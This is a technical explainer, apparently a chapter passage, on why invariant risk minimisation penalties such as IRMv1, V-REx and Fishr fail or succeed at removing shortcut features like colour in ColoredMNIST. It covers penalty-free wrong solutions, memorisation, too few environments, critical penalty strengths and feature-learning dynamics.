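At λ = 100, the model relies on colour about 17 times as much as the simple estimate suggests. Its decisions still follow shape because a is larger than b, so its accuracy would be 75% in every environment. But its test loss is higher than 0.5, the loss of a predictor that always outputs zero, because it is overconfident on examples where colour is misleading.

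For heavy penalties, the leftover colour weight is about 105/λ under IRMv1 and about 47/λ under V-REx. It never reaches zero at a finite λ, as with any penalty that is smooth at the right solution, but at λ = 100,000 it is around a thousandth, far too small to change any decision. The networks used cross-entropy and this model uses squared loss, so the figures do not transfer exactly, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to account for the drift. A weak penalty is therefore a poor explanation at the penalty weights used in this experiment, though it is a good one at moderate weights.

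Spectral decoupling differs in that it penalises only the size of the outputs. For any input pattern, the best output is therefore smaller but has the same sign as the average label for that pattern. In the two-bit model, its best predictor makes the same decisions as ERM at every penalty weight, and so follows colour. Any benefit must come from the path training takes or from stopping early. This fits a later experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained only the last layer. Accuracy still drifted under spectral decoupling, while most of the other methods maintained accuracy better.

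### Wrong solutions that incur no penalty

The second explanation is that the constraint itself admits the wrong predictor. To find such predictors, separate the part of the IRMv1 derivative that depends on the environment from the part that does not:

g_e = (a² + b² − aρ) + s_e·b·(2aρ − 1).

If g_e is zero for two different values of s_e, both parts must be zero, and then g_e is zero for every s_e. The second part vanishes if b = 0, which leads to the zero predictor and the shape-only predictor. It also vanishes if a = 1/(2ρ). Putting that into the first part gives

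b² = ½ − 1/(4ρ²).

Kamath and colleagues first found these extra solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou then supplied the closed form. For ρ = 0.8, where shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, one such solution is 0.625·x1 + 0.331·x2. It relies heavily on colour, yet its IRMv1 penalty is zero in every environment, including those where the correlation between colour and the label is reversed.

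The penalty doesn't rule out this predictor because it checks only whether rescaling all the outputs by a common factor would help. Suppose colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time. When both bits are +1, the predictor outputs 0.96 and the average label is 0.95. When shape is +1 and colour is −1, it outputs 0.29 and the average label is 0.38. The first output is slightly too high and the second is too low, but the two errors cancel exactly in the derivative. A classifier free to adjust each output separately could correct both errors, so the predictor fails the original IRM constraint but passes the relaxed one.

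This predictor and the shape-only one both have zero penalty, so the choice between them depends only on average loss, whatever the value of λ. If colour disagrees with the label 11% of the time in one training environment and 40% in the other, the wrong predictor has the lower average loss, 0.169 compared with 0.180 for the right one.

Kamath and colleagues worked through a case with colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. They compared the losses in a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time:

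| Predictor | Reliance on shape, a | Reliance on colour, b | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Best with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Here the penalty does harm by moving the solution smoothly, as λ grows from zero, from the ERM predictor to one that relies on colour even more. Adding training environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. Penalised training selects the right predictor only if the average disagreement rate is roughly between 29% and 71%, which makes colour a weak predictor over the training data as a whole.

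The formula for b² also limits when this failure can occur. It has a real, nonzero solution only if ρ² is above ½, which means that shape disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure with the logistic loss, but only when the disagreement rate is below 7.7%. In ColoredMNIST the rate is 25%, so these solutions cannot explain the drift that Zhang and colleagues saw there. The limit is still awkward, because it means IRMv1 is at risk when the invariant feature is *more* reliable.

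In real networks the failure is less clear-cut. Kamath and colleagues trained networks with squared loss on images with the troublesome correlations, and IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM on the original ColoredMNIST. The difference was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour in separate branches, as the two-bit model does. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, found a larger effect with the same correlations, with an average accuracy of 76.9% for IRMv1 and 83.1% for ERM. The wrong solution cannot explain the whole gap, because in the two-bit model all three predictors in the table follow shape, so they differ in confidence but have identical accuracy. Optimisation problems that IRMv1 has anyway may account for some of it.

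Adding the V-REx penalty removes the wrong solutions. With the flip rates of 0.11 and 0.4, the wrong predictor has losses of 0.121 and 0.217, and V-REx penalises that difference. In general, the variance of the losses is

b²·(1 − aρ)²·(variance of s_e).

At the wrong solution aρ is ½, so the variance is positive. The variance would vanish at a = 1/ρ, but there the IRMv1 penalty is positive unless shape predicts the label perfectly. Only the two predictors that satisfy the original constraint therefore have both penalties at zero, which is why a method called IRMX combines the penalties. For flip rates of 0.11 and 0.4, a V-REx weight of about 5 is enough to make the shape-only predictor better than the wrong solution, but rates of 0.2 and 0.25 require about 300, because the losses differ so little between such similar environments. IRMX also shares V-REx's weakness when one environment has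 noisier labels than another.

### Sampling error and memorisation

Neither explanation accounts for the drift on ColoredMNIST at λ = 100,000. But both calculations assume exact correlations and a two-weight model, and the experiment had neither.

With 25,000 images per environment, the correlation between shape and label will differ from 0.5 by about 0.005 through chance alone. In the sample, then, even shape is not exactly invariant. When there are two environments, the model can still bring the IRMv1 penalty to zero by using colour to make up the difference. For the ColoredMNIST correlations, the colour weight this takes is approximately

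(difference in shape correlation) / (difference in colour correlation).

A typical value is 0.008/0.2 = 0.04, and it may have either sign. A larger λ does not reduce it, because the penalty itself produces it. Similar environments are a problem because the sampling error is divided by the difference in colour correlation, so halving that difference doubles the effect of the same error.

With three environments, the two weights generally cannot satisfy three slightly inconsistent conditions unless both are zero. Kamath and colleagues simulated this inconsistency by shifting the flip rates of three environments by at most 0.005. For small λ, IRMv1 behaved as it did with the exact rates, but as λ grew it jumped to the zero predictor. They suggest increasing λ only as the dataset grows, at a suitable rate, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of setting λ = 100,000 for a fixed set of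 images.

A colour weight of 0.04 would not reverse a decision based on shape. Memorisation, mentioned earlier as a reason not to switch the penalty on too late, can do much more damage. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) proves that any model with zero training loss in every environment is a solution of IRM and minimises the IRMv1 objective for every λ. This holds whether or not the model uses the shortcut, because no other classifier can do better in any environment and the IRMv1 penalty is also zero. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows the stronger result that interpolation (fitting the training labels exactly) can make invariance impossible.

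Lin and colleagues measured the share of test images for which changing the shortcut could change the network's prediction. After long training with ERM alone, the IRM penalty had fallen almost to zero, but 60–70% of predictions still depended on colour. When they trained with IRMv1, V-REx and a third method, InvRat, the penalties also fell to zero, but 20–40% of predictions still depended on colour.

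This suggests how a network might leave a perfect starting point. It can lower its training loss by memorising the labels that contradict the digit's shape, and the more it memorises, the less the penalty restrains its use of colour. This account is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues plotted only test accuracy, which cannot show whether the network was memorising at the time.

### Less data and wider networks

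If memorisation is to blame, IRM methods should get worse with fewer training images and with larger networks. Lin and colleagues tested both. These are their test accuracies on ColoredMNIST for a network with 390 units in each hidden layer:

| Training images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (no colour) | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
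| V-REx | 69.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% | 32.6% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 is only five points better than ERM, while the oracle has lost just eight points. There is still enough data to learn the digits, but the penalty has almost stopped working.

Ordinary protection against overfitting helps only partly. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95% accuracy in training and 22% at test. Stronger weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50% but lowered training accuracy to 65%, and still more weight decay left both near 50%. The network had stopped memorising but had not learned shape well enough to use it in place of colour. Early stopping added at most a few points.

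Bayesian IRM, the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers. It estimates one distribution from each environment and another from the pooled data, and penalises the features if an environment's own distribution fits its data better than the shared one does. A classifier that happens to fit a small sample perfectly counts for less, because the distribution also includes many others that do not. The method takes about 1.5 times as long to train as IRMv1 on ColoredMNIST. The problem remains on CifarMnist, where each picture joins a photograph (the invariant part) to a digit (the shortcut). Bayesian IRM reached 59.3% there, compared with 51.3% for IRMv1 and 83.7% for the oracle.

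Memorisation explains only part of the decline. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear model with four inputs, which has far too few weights to memorise 500 examples. Its test error under IRMv1 still rose from 2.2 with 5,000 training examples to 13.8 with 500, compared with an oracle error of about 1. Sampling error is a better explanation for this rise, and it presumably contributes to the ColoredMNIST figures too.

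The penalties also tend to work less well in larger networks. With 10,000 images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units cut the accuracy of V-REx from 55.2% to 32.4%, and that of Bayesian IRM from 67.4% to 63.5%. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison with more methods, averaging accuracy over 19 test environments with different colour-flip rates. Nearly all the methods, including their own, got worse above 390 units. Arjovsky and colleagues used that width in the original ColoredMNIST experiment and later work copied it, so many of the published results come from a network small enough for the penalties to have some effect.

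This is the optimisation-generalisation dilemma in another form. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) call it a basic contradiction in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, because large networks are easier to train but their extra capacity lets them overfit, which ruins the generalisation that IRM is supposed to provide. They therefore make the network sparse, so that it trains at full size but uses only some of its capacity. In the width experiment, sparse IRM was among the three methods that held up best beyond 800 units. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* analyses what the original sparse formulation can guarantee with finite data.

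### The part played by the optimiser

The optimiser could also move a network away from a good starting point. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, whose first steps change nearly every weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0005, even if the gradients are tiny. Starting close to the minimum therefore gives little protection, and at λ = 100,000 a small step in the wrong direction is enough to raise the penalty sharply. It is unclear how much of the drift this caused.

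Using smaller batches raises accuracy slightly. Most IRM experiments on ColoredMNIST compute each step from all 50,000 images. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues switched seven methods to batches of about 1,000 and retuned them, and the methods' mean accuracy over the 19 test environments rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. The noise in small batches probably helps a network leave poor minima. But the oracle, a network trained on grey images, got 73.4%, so most of the gap remained.

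Changing the solver can matter more. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two ways of minimising the IRMv1 objective on a variant of ColoredMNIST. With a fixed penalty method, the training and test losses both ended at 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives both classes equal probability on every image. With an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts how strongly each constraint is enforced during training, the training loss was 0.17 and the test loss 0.47. The oracle's losses were 0.22 and 0.24. The second solver did not get stuck near the zero predictor, but its training loss was below the oracle's and its test loss about twice as high. This suggests that it ended with a predictor that still used colour, which is the second half of the dilemma.

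### Too few environments

Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the training environments may not contain enough information to identify the shortcut. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this happens for linear models. Suppose the shortcut consists of d features. If there are more than d training environments, and they differ in a sufficiently general way, every nonzero predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only invariant features. With d environments or fewer, there is generally a predictor that satisfies the constraint but uses the shortcut and has a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so IRM would choose it instead.

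A small example shows where the count comes from. Suppose photographs of cows and camels have two shortcuts, grass and sunlight, and the label Y is +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the first country, the measurement of grass centres on 2Y and the measurement of sunlight on Y. In the second, grass centres on Y and sunlight on 2Y. Both measurements have the same amount of independent noise everywhere. Each shortcut alone changes between the countries, but their sum centres on 3Y in both, with the same noise, so it looks invariant. It even satisfies the full IRM constraint, and its losses are equal in the two countries, so V-REx does not penalise it either. In a third country where both relations reverse, the sum centres on −3Y and predictions based on it are wrong.

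A third training environment in which both measurements centre on 2Y would rule out the sum, which centres on 4Y there, and no other weighted sum of the two stays the same across all three environments. Each new environment adds one condition, and there must be enough conditions to rule out every combination of d shortcuts.

ColoredMNIST has one shortcut and two environments, so it meets the requirement, and a third environment should add little. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found roughly this. IRMv1 averaged 67.4% with colour-flip rates of 0.1 and 0.15, and 67.1% when they added a third environment with a rate of 0.2. By contrast, nobody knows how many shortcuts photographs contain, and PACS, the collection of photographs and drawings, has only four environments in total. IRMv1 averaged 68.9% on it and ERM 70.0%. Under the theory, the penalty should not help in such a case, although memorisation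 and poor optimisation could produce the same result.

A theorem by Kamath and colleagues seems to contradict this count. If the inputs can take only finitely many values and the probabilities in each environment are analytic (very smooth) functions of some underlying parameter, then almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that the full IRM constraint should accept. Two can be enough because finitely many values can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, and a bad grouping would look invariant in both environments only by coincidence. With continuous measurements, a model can tune its weights until that coincidence occurs, as with the sum of grass and sunlight. The theorem also depends on the probabilities being analytic. Kamath and colleagues show that if they are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments can fail to reveal what happens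 in the rest.

For non-linear models, the guarantee is weaker still. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski construct a classifier that comes exponentially close to the best value of the objective, yet relies on the shortcut for most test inputs when the test environment differs enough. It behaves like the invariant predictor in the regions where nearly all the training data lie and uses the shortcut elsewhere. No penalty computed on the training data can detect this switch. The construction needs environments that barely overlap and a function that changes abruptly at the edge of the data. Lin and colleagues doubt that it describes ordinary networks.

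The training environments can also vary too little to distinguish between two invariant features. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, each of two features has a fixed relation to the label, but the second is sometimes absent and takes the value 0. If the second is present more often than the first in all the training environments, IRM selects the second. In a new environment where the second feature is always absent, the predictor outputs zero for every input, even though it never violated the constraint.

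*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 overfits to the few environments it has, and extrapolates the penalty to imitate a more varied set. How much this helps depends on what the extrapolation adds. In the example with grass and sunlight, extending the straight line through the two countries gives environments where the measurements centre on (2 − t)Y and (1 + t)Y. These still sum to 3Y for every t, so the extrapolation doesn't remove the false invariant.

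*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, builds training environments in which the strength of the shortcut varies by design. This provides the variation that IRM needs, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is. When the environments are simply different hospitals or countries, some shortcuts may not vary between them.

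## How a shortcut fades or vanishes as the penalty weight grows

In the two-bit model, neither IRMv1 nor V-REx removes colour completely at any finite penalty weight λ. Some other penalties remove a feature completely once λ passes a certain value, although a still larger λ can remove the invariant features too. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) shows how to tell from a penalty's formula whether it will remove a shortcut or only weaken it. For a simple model, the paper also gives the λ at which a feature disappears.

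### A feature's influence as a product of two weights

In a network with a hidden layer, a feature reaches the output through at least two weights. The simplest model has one feature X, a first-layer weight u and a second-layer weight v, so the prediction is u·v·X. The product β = u·v is the feature's influence on the prediction, which Wang and colleagues call its loading. Four other quantities matter:

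- s, the *signal*, is the average of X·Y, and measures how well the feature predicts the label;
- q, the *loss curvature*, is the average of X², and sets how quickly the loss bends upwards as β grows;
- μ is the strength of weight decay, the standard term ½μ(u² + v²) that keeps weights small;
- γ, the *sensitivity*, measures how much the feature differs between environments, and is zero for a perfectly stable feature.

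Up to a constant, the squared loss is −sβ + ½qβ². Adding weight decay and two kinds of penalty gives

J = −s·uv + ½q·u²v² + ½μ(u² + v²) + ½λ₂γ·u² + ½λ₄γ·u²v².

The λ₂ term is a *quadratic* penalty because it squares a weight, and the λ₄ term is *quartic* because it multiplies four weights together. A real penalty usually contains many powers, but if it works, the shortcut ends up with little influence and the lowest power dominates. For example, when u and v are both 0.1, u² is 0.01 and u²v² is only 0.0001. Physicists use the same kind of expansion to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature, with temperature in the role of λ.

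Many pairs of u and v give the same β, so the next step is to find the cheapest pair. The terms in u² and v² cost ½(μ + λ₂γ)u² + ½μv². For a fixed product, this is lowest when the two parts are equal, and the cost is then |β|·√(μ(μ + λ₂γ)). Hoff (2016), in *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization*, proves the version with equal coefficients for any number of features: squared penalties on two weights amount to a penalty on the absolute value of their product. Statisticians call this absolute-value penalty the lasso, and use it to set unimportant coefficients to exactly zero. In terms of β alone, the objective is now

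J = −sβ + ½(q + λ₄γ)β² + √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))·|β|.

Near zero, the signal pulls β away from zero with a slope of |s|, and the last term pushes it back with a constant slope of √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)). If the push is at least as strong as the pull, β stays at zero. Otherwise the minimum is at

**|β| = [|s| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))] / (q + λ₄γ).**

The numerator reaches zero at the *critical strength*

**λ_c = (s²/μ − μ) / γ.**

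A quadratic penalty subtracts from the signal and can reduce it to zero, while a quartic penalty only divides what is left, so the result is never zero. Both formulas are exact for squared loss in this model. Cross-entropy has the same form near zero, so the formula for β is approximately correct for it when the influence is small.

The critical strength λ_c also depends on the weight decay μ. Without weight decay, making u tiny and v huge would avoid the quadratic penalty without changing any prediction. Halving μ roughly doubles λ_c, so a penalty weight tuned at one level of weight decay may be useless at another.

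### The usable range of λ

Take a weight decay of 0.1 and a loss curvature of 1. Let the shortcut have a signal of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 1, and let a fairly stable feature have a signal of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.05. The critical strength is (0.49/0.1 − 0.1)/1 = 4.8 for the shortcut and (0.25/0.1 − 0.1)/0.05 = 48 for the stable feature. Treating each feature on its own, the loading formula gives these influences:

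| Strength | Quadratic: shortcut | Quadratic: stable feature | Quartic: shortcut | Quartic: stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.300 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.120 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.055 | 0.267 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.160 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.114 |

With the quadratic penalty, any strength from 4.8 up to 48 removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. The lower end of this range is better, because the stable feature loses influence as the penalty grows. The range exists only if the stable feature has the higher critical strength, which depends on its signal as well as its sensitivity. If its sensitivity were 0.6, still well below the shortcut's, its critical strength would be 4, and the penalty would remove it before the shortcut.

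The quartic penalty has no such range. At a strength of 10, the shortcut has about a fifth as much influence as the stable feature. Raising the strength further shrinks the influence of both. The ratio of the shortcut's influence to the stable feature's approaches 0.075 but never falls below it, so beyond some point a heavier penalty mostly makes all the outputs smaller.

In practice, two features that both predict the label also affect each other, because using one leaves less for the other to explain. This changes the exact values, but a quadratic penalty with a finite weight can still remove a feature.

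### Where the methods fall

Wang and colleagues expanded the formulas of more than a dozen methods in this way, including some not yet described here. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes MMD and CORAL as matching the distribution of the network's features across environments, and DANN as doing the same with an adversarial network. GroupDRO gives more weight to environments with larger losses, Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG uses meta-learning.

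| Method | Lowest-order effect | Expected result as the strength grows |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on feature means, Gaussian MMD, CORAL on means and covariances, IGA | Quadratic | Removes a feature at a finite strength |
| CORAL on covariances only, Fishr, V-REx | Quartic | Shrinks a feature gradually |
| IRMv1 | Quartic, with higher powers of both signs | May reverse direction, or drop sharply at large strengths |
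| GroupDRO | Reweights the loss | Weakens the shortcut at first, then may level off above zero |
| DANN | Changes during training | May be unstable and vary with the random seed |
| Fish, MLDG | Either sign | Suppresses some features at small strengths, unstable at large ones |
| ERM, Mixup | No fixed penalty | No controlled suppression |

CORAL appears twice because the original method compares only covariances, while the version in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's widely used testbed also compares means. Comparing means as well lets the penalty remove a shortcut rather than only shrink it.

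Two penalties in the same class can treat an invariant feature very differently. The leading term of V-REx is β² times the *variance* of the feature's signal across environments, and the leading term of IRMv1 is β² times the *average squared signal*. An invariant feature's signal has no variance across environments, so only IRMv1 penalises the feature near zero, which is why IRMv1 has a trap at the zero predictor.

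V-REx is quartic only if a model that outputs zero has the same loss in every environment. That holds for labels of ±1, but it can fail in regression when the labels vary more in one environment than in another. V-REx then also has a quadratic term, which can either suppress or strengthen the shortcut.

With Fish, a larger penalty weight can lead to larger network weights. In the one-feature model, its reward for agreement between gradients contains a sixth power of the network weights, while the loss grows only with the fourth, so the objective has no lower bound for any positive λ. A large enough λ also destabilises the region near zero. Wang and colleagues had to cut off their curves for Fish and MLDG where training first became numerically unstable.

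A quadratic leading term does not help if the penalty measures the wrong thing. MMD on feature means penalises differences in how common a feature is across environments, whether or not its relation to the label changes. In ColoredMNIST, red and green are equally common in both training environments, so in the product model this penalty has no effect on colour. Conversely, it would penalise an invariant feature that is more common in one hospital than in another.

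### Tests on small models

Wang and colleagues first tested how strong a shortcut's signal must be before the model starts to learn it. They used exact averages instead of sampled data, started the weights near zero, and recorded when the weights began to grow. Quadratic penalties raised the required signal, while quartic penalties barely changed it. The predictions were correct to within 0.000005, which confirms the algebra but is only weak evidence about real training.

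In a harder test, Wang and colleagues estimated the critical strength from models trained on 512 samples per environment. They trained models at many strengths, found where the shortcut's influence fell to zero, and only then compared the result with the formula. The estimates followed the predictions for all five quadratic objectives. Adding a quartic term reduced the influence without changing the critical strength, as the formula predicts. However, they left out 24 of the 52 settings because these had too few clear measurements near the transition, so the agreement covers only the cases where the transition was easy to locate.

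The next experiment gave the model a stable feature, a shortcut and four noise features, with the shortcut reversed at test. The penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 training samples per environment than with 8,192, because sampling error gives even a perfectly stable feature a small measured sensitivity. For MMD on feature means, this sensitivity averaged 0.0286 with 256 samples and 0.0005 with 8,192. Using these values, the experiment's signal of 0.6 and its weight decay of 0.2, the formula for λ_c gives the stable feature a critical strength of about 56 with 256 samples and about 3,000 with 8,192. The shortcut's critical strength is below 1 in both cases, so more data widens the range of usable penalty strengths by raising its upper limit.

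More varied environments widen this range by reducing its lower limit. In a linear model from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), the invariance penalty on a given amount of shortcut grows with the square of the largest difference in the shortcut's strength between environments. If sensitivity follows the same rule, halving that difference quadruples the critical penalty strength but leaves the stable feature's chance sensitivity unchanged.

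Wang and colleagues then trained non-linear (ReLU) networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 32 units on the larger datasets. Quadratic penalties still controlled the shortcut at a finite penalty strength λ, and quartic penalties still left some of it. The values of λ at which this happened varied with the network, so the theory predicts the shape of the curve but not which λ to use.

### The MNIST test

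For an image test, Wang and colleagues used the digit task from ColoredMNIST, in which 25% of labels are flipped, but replaced colour with a bright marker in the corner. The marker's correlation with the label averaged 0.70 across the four training environments and was −0.70 at test. In one version, all four environments contained the same digit images with the same flipped labels, so only the marker differed. In the other, each environment had its own images, matched to be as similar as possible.

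The results use AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a perfect digit classifier would get 0.75 at test. *Marker response* is how much the output changes when the marker is turned on or off, relative to ERM.

| Environments | Method and strength | Marker response | AUC on true digit class | Test AUC |
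|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| | MMD on means, 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| | Fishr, 30,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different images | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| | V-REx, 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| | Fishr, 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| | Fishr, 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When the environments shared their images, several penalties nearly eliminated the model's response to the marker without weakening its response to the digits. Quartic penalties did as well as quadratic ones, since a feature with no sensitivity can remain even at a very large λ. When the environments had different images, these gains shrank by more than a third. V-REx reduced the marker response to 9%, but the outputs for different digits also moved closer together, so the remaining response could still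 change how the model ranked the test images. Each environment in this version also had only a quarter as many training images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mismatched images from the effect of less data.

These networks started from random weights with the penalty on from the first step, a setup that had failed for every method on ColoredMNIST. V-REx succeeded with shared images, which supports the idea that small chance differences between environments, multiplied by a huge λ, disrupt its early training. The evidence is indirect, because the shortcut, the batch size and other settings also differed from the ColoredMNIST experiments.

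The test also favoured MMD. Wang and colleagues made the marker more common in some environments than in others, and its frequency varied about eleven times as much as its correlation with the label. A shortcut equally common in every environment would have been much harder to detect by comparing means.

### Slow training near the critical strength

At the critical penalty strength λ_c, the effects of the signal and the penalty cancel when the shortcut weight is near zero, so the objective is almost flat there. This slows gradient descent, and the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to 1/|λ − λ_c|. In the worked example, with a learning rate of 0.03, reducing a small remaining shortcut weight to a tenth of its size takes about 1,500 steps at λ = 10 and about 20,000 at λ = 5, just above the critical value of 4.8.

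Wang and colleagues measured how quickly trained models recover by pushing them slightly away from the minimum and counting the steps until 90% of the disturbance had gone. Their predictions were within 0.6% of the measured counts. Recovery slowed sharply near the critical penalty strength with quadratic penalties, but not with quartic ones. IRMv1's higher-order terms produced a limited peak in recovery time.

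Values of the penalty weight λ just above the shortcut's critical value best preserve the stable feature, but training is also slowest there. Someone who stops training early may find the shortcut still in use and conclude that λ is too small. Raising λ would seem to fix the problem, but it would weaken the stable feature.

The same behaviour occurs under plain weight decay. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) find that in linear networks with many inputs and outputs and one hidden layer, each feature vanishes at its own strength of weight decay. At exactly that strength, the feature shrinks only as one over the square root of training time.

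### Deeper networks and unknown sensitivities

With more than one hidden layer, a feature's influence is a product of three or more weights, which changes how it disappears. For three weights, the smallest penalty that can produce an influence β is proportional to |β|^(2/3). The slope of this penalty becomes infinite at zero, so zero is always a local minimum. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, prove that under weight decay the best solution in such linear networks jumps to zero instead of shrinking to it smoothly. Ladewig and colleagues also find hysteresis, meaning that a feature lost as the regularisation strength rises does not return at the same point when the strength falls again. If invariance penalties behave in the same way, lowering λ after setting it too high may not bring back a lost invariant feature.

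Some evidence also comes from non-linear networks. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) links sudden changes in MNIST classifiers under rising weight decay to the networks losing particular features. Wang and colleagues found the same broad difference between quadratic and quartic penalties in deeper ReLU networks, but their formulas for the critical strength and the loading do not cover such sudden changes.

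The theory describes equilibria, the points where training settles, and mostly leaves out how a network finds its features. Wang and colleagues also kept each penalty's weight constant throughout training. Ramé and colleagues switch on Fishr's penalty only after a warm-up period, so the Fishr curves describe the penalty more than the method as people use it.

A more basic difficulty is that sensitivity may depend on how features are combined. Wang and colleagues built an example in which one feature carries the label signal plus a background that varies between environments, and another carries the same background with the opposite sign. Each feature is sensitive, but adding them cancels the background. Penalising each feature separately destroyed this useful combination. A penalty based on a matrix of sensitivities, which also records how the features vary together, kept the combination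 and removed a separate shortcut.

That penalty used the true matrix, which the experimenters knew because they had generated the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite number of training environments does not uniquely determine the matrix without further assumptions. In the earlier example of grass and sunlight in two countries, the changes in the two shortcuts also cancel when the shortcuts are added together, so a matrix estimated from those countries would give their sum a sensitivity of zero. The penalty would then leave this combined shortcut unpenalised at every λ.

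## Building rich features before the penalty is applied

A strong penalty prevents a randomly initialised network from learning features, so Zhang and colleagues separate learning the features from choosing among them. They first train the network to learn a *rich representation*, which includes many different predictors of the label, not just the easiest to learn. They apply the penalty only after this stage.

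A network that already predicts the label starts well away from the trap at the zero predictor. The features it has already learned also matter, because gradient descent adjusts existing features more readily than it builds new ones. If some units respond to shape and others to colour, the last layer can stop using colour by changing a few weights, but if the network has learned only colour, the last layer has no other feature to use. Pretraining with ERM moves the network away from the zero predictor, but it may not teach the network the shape feature.

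### What ERM learns about shape and colour

Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that ERM learns both the shape and colour features in the two-layer convolutional network from their IRMv1 proof, with a linear activation. The result requires that shape and colour each disagree with the label less than half the time, and that colour disagrees less often than shape on average. It also requires enough data, small starting weights, little noise and a suitable step size. Under these conditions, the colour feature grows by more than the shape feature at every step.

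The two-bit model shows how the proof works. Let the output be a·x1 + b·x2 as before, but use the logistic loss. With the ColoredMNIST flip rates, the pooled training data contain four kinds of example:

| Agrees with the label | Share of examples | Loss depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% | a + b |
| Colour only | 21.25% | b − a |
| Shape only | 11.25% | b − a |
| Neither | 3.75% | a + b |

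The sum a + b and the difference b − a therefore evolve separately. There are more colour-only than shape-only examples, so the difference grows from the first step and keeps growing until the pulls from the two kinds balance. From zero weights, colour starts out growing 1.4 times as fast as shape. Training ends at

a = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 and b = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

The final shape weight of 1.10 equals that of the best shape-only predictor, whereas under squared loss it was too low (0.29 instead of 0.5). ERM therefore learns shape completely in this model, and it fails at test only because b is larger than a, so every decision follows colour.

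ERM models fail in new environments, even though their features are often good enough to succeed there. Researchers have shown that the features are good enough by keeping them and retraining only the network's last layer on a small dataset without the shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found that networks tend to form two groups of neurons, one for the shortcut and one for the feature that determines the label, and that retraining the last layer helps mainly by shrinking the weights attached to the shortcut group. The shortcut neurons remain even after the network has learned the other feature well.

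In Theorem 4.1, features differ only in how often they agree with the label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that how hard a feature is to learn also matters, and for non-linear activations they argue only that the early phase of training should look similar. Qiu and colleagues varied difficulty directly. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and in one set of experiments each feature is the product of certain entries, which becomes harder to learn as more entries are included. The true feature always determines the label, and an easier shortcut agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples.

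The easier the shortcut was to learn, the more it slowed learning of the true feature, and even a shortcut almost as hard as the true feature slowed it noticeably. Strengthening the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which learning time rose steeply. With unlimited data, the network still learned the true feature perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. With limited data, slower learning reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves, using an approximation for very wide networks, that the shortcut is learned faster in the early stages. ERM pretraining may therefore end, or start to overfit, before the network has learned the harder feature.

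### What IRMv1 does with well-learned and poorly learned features

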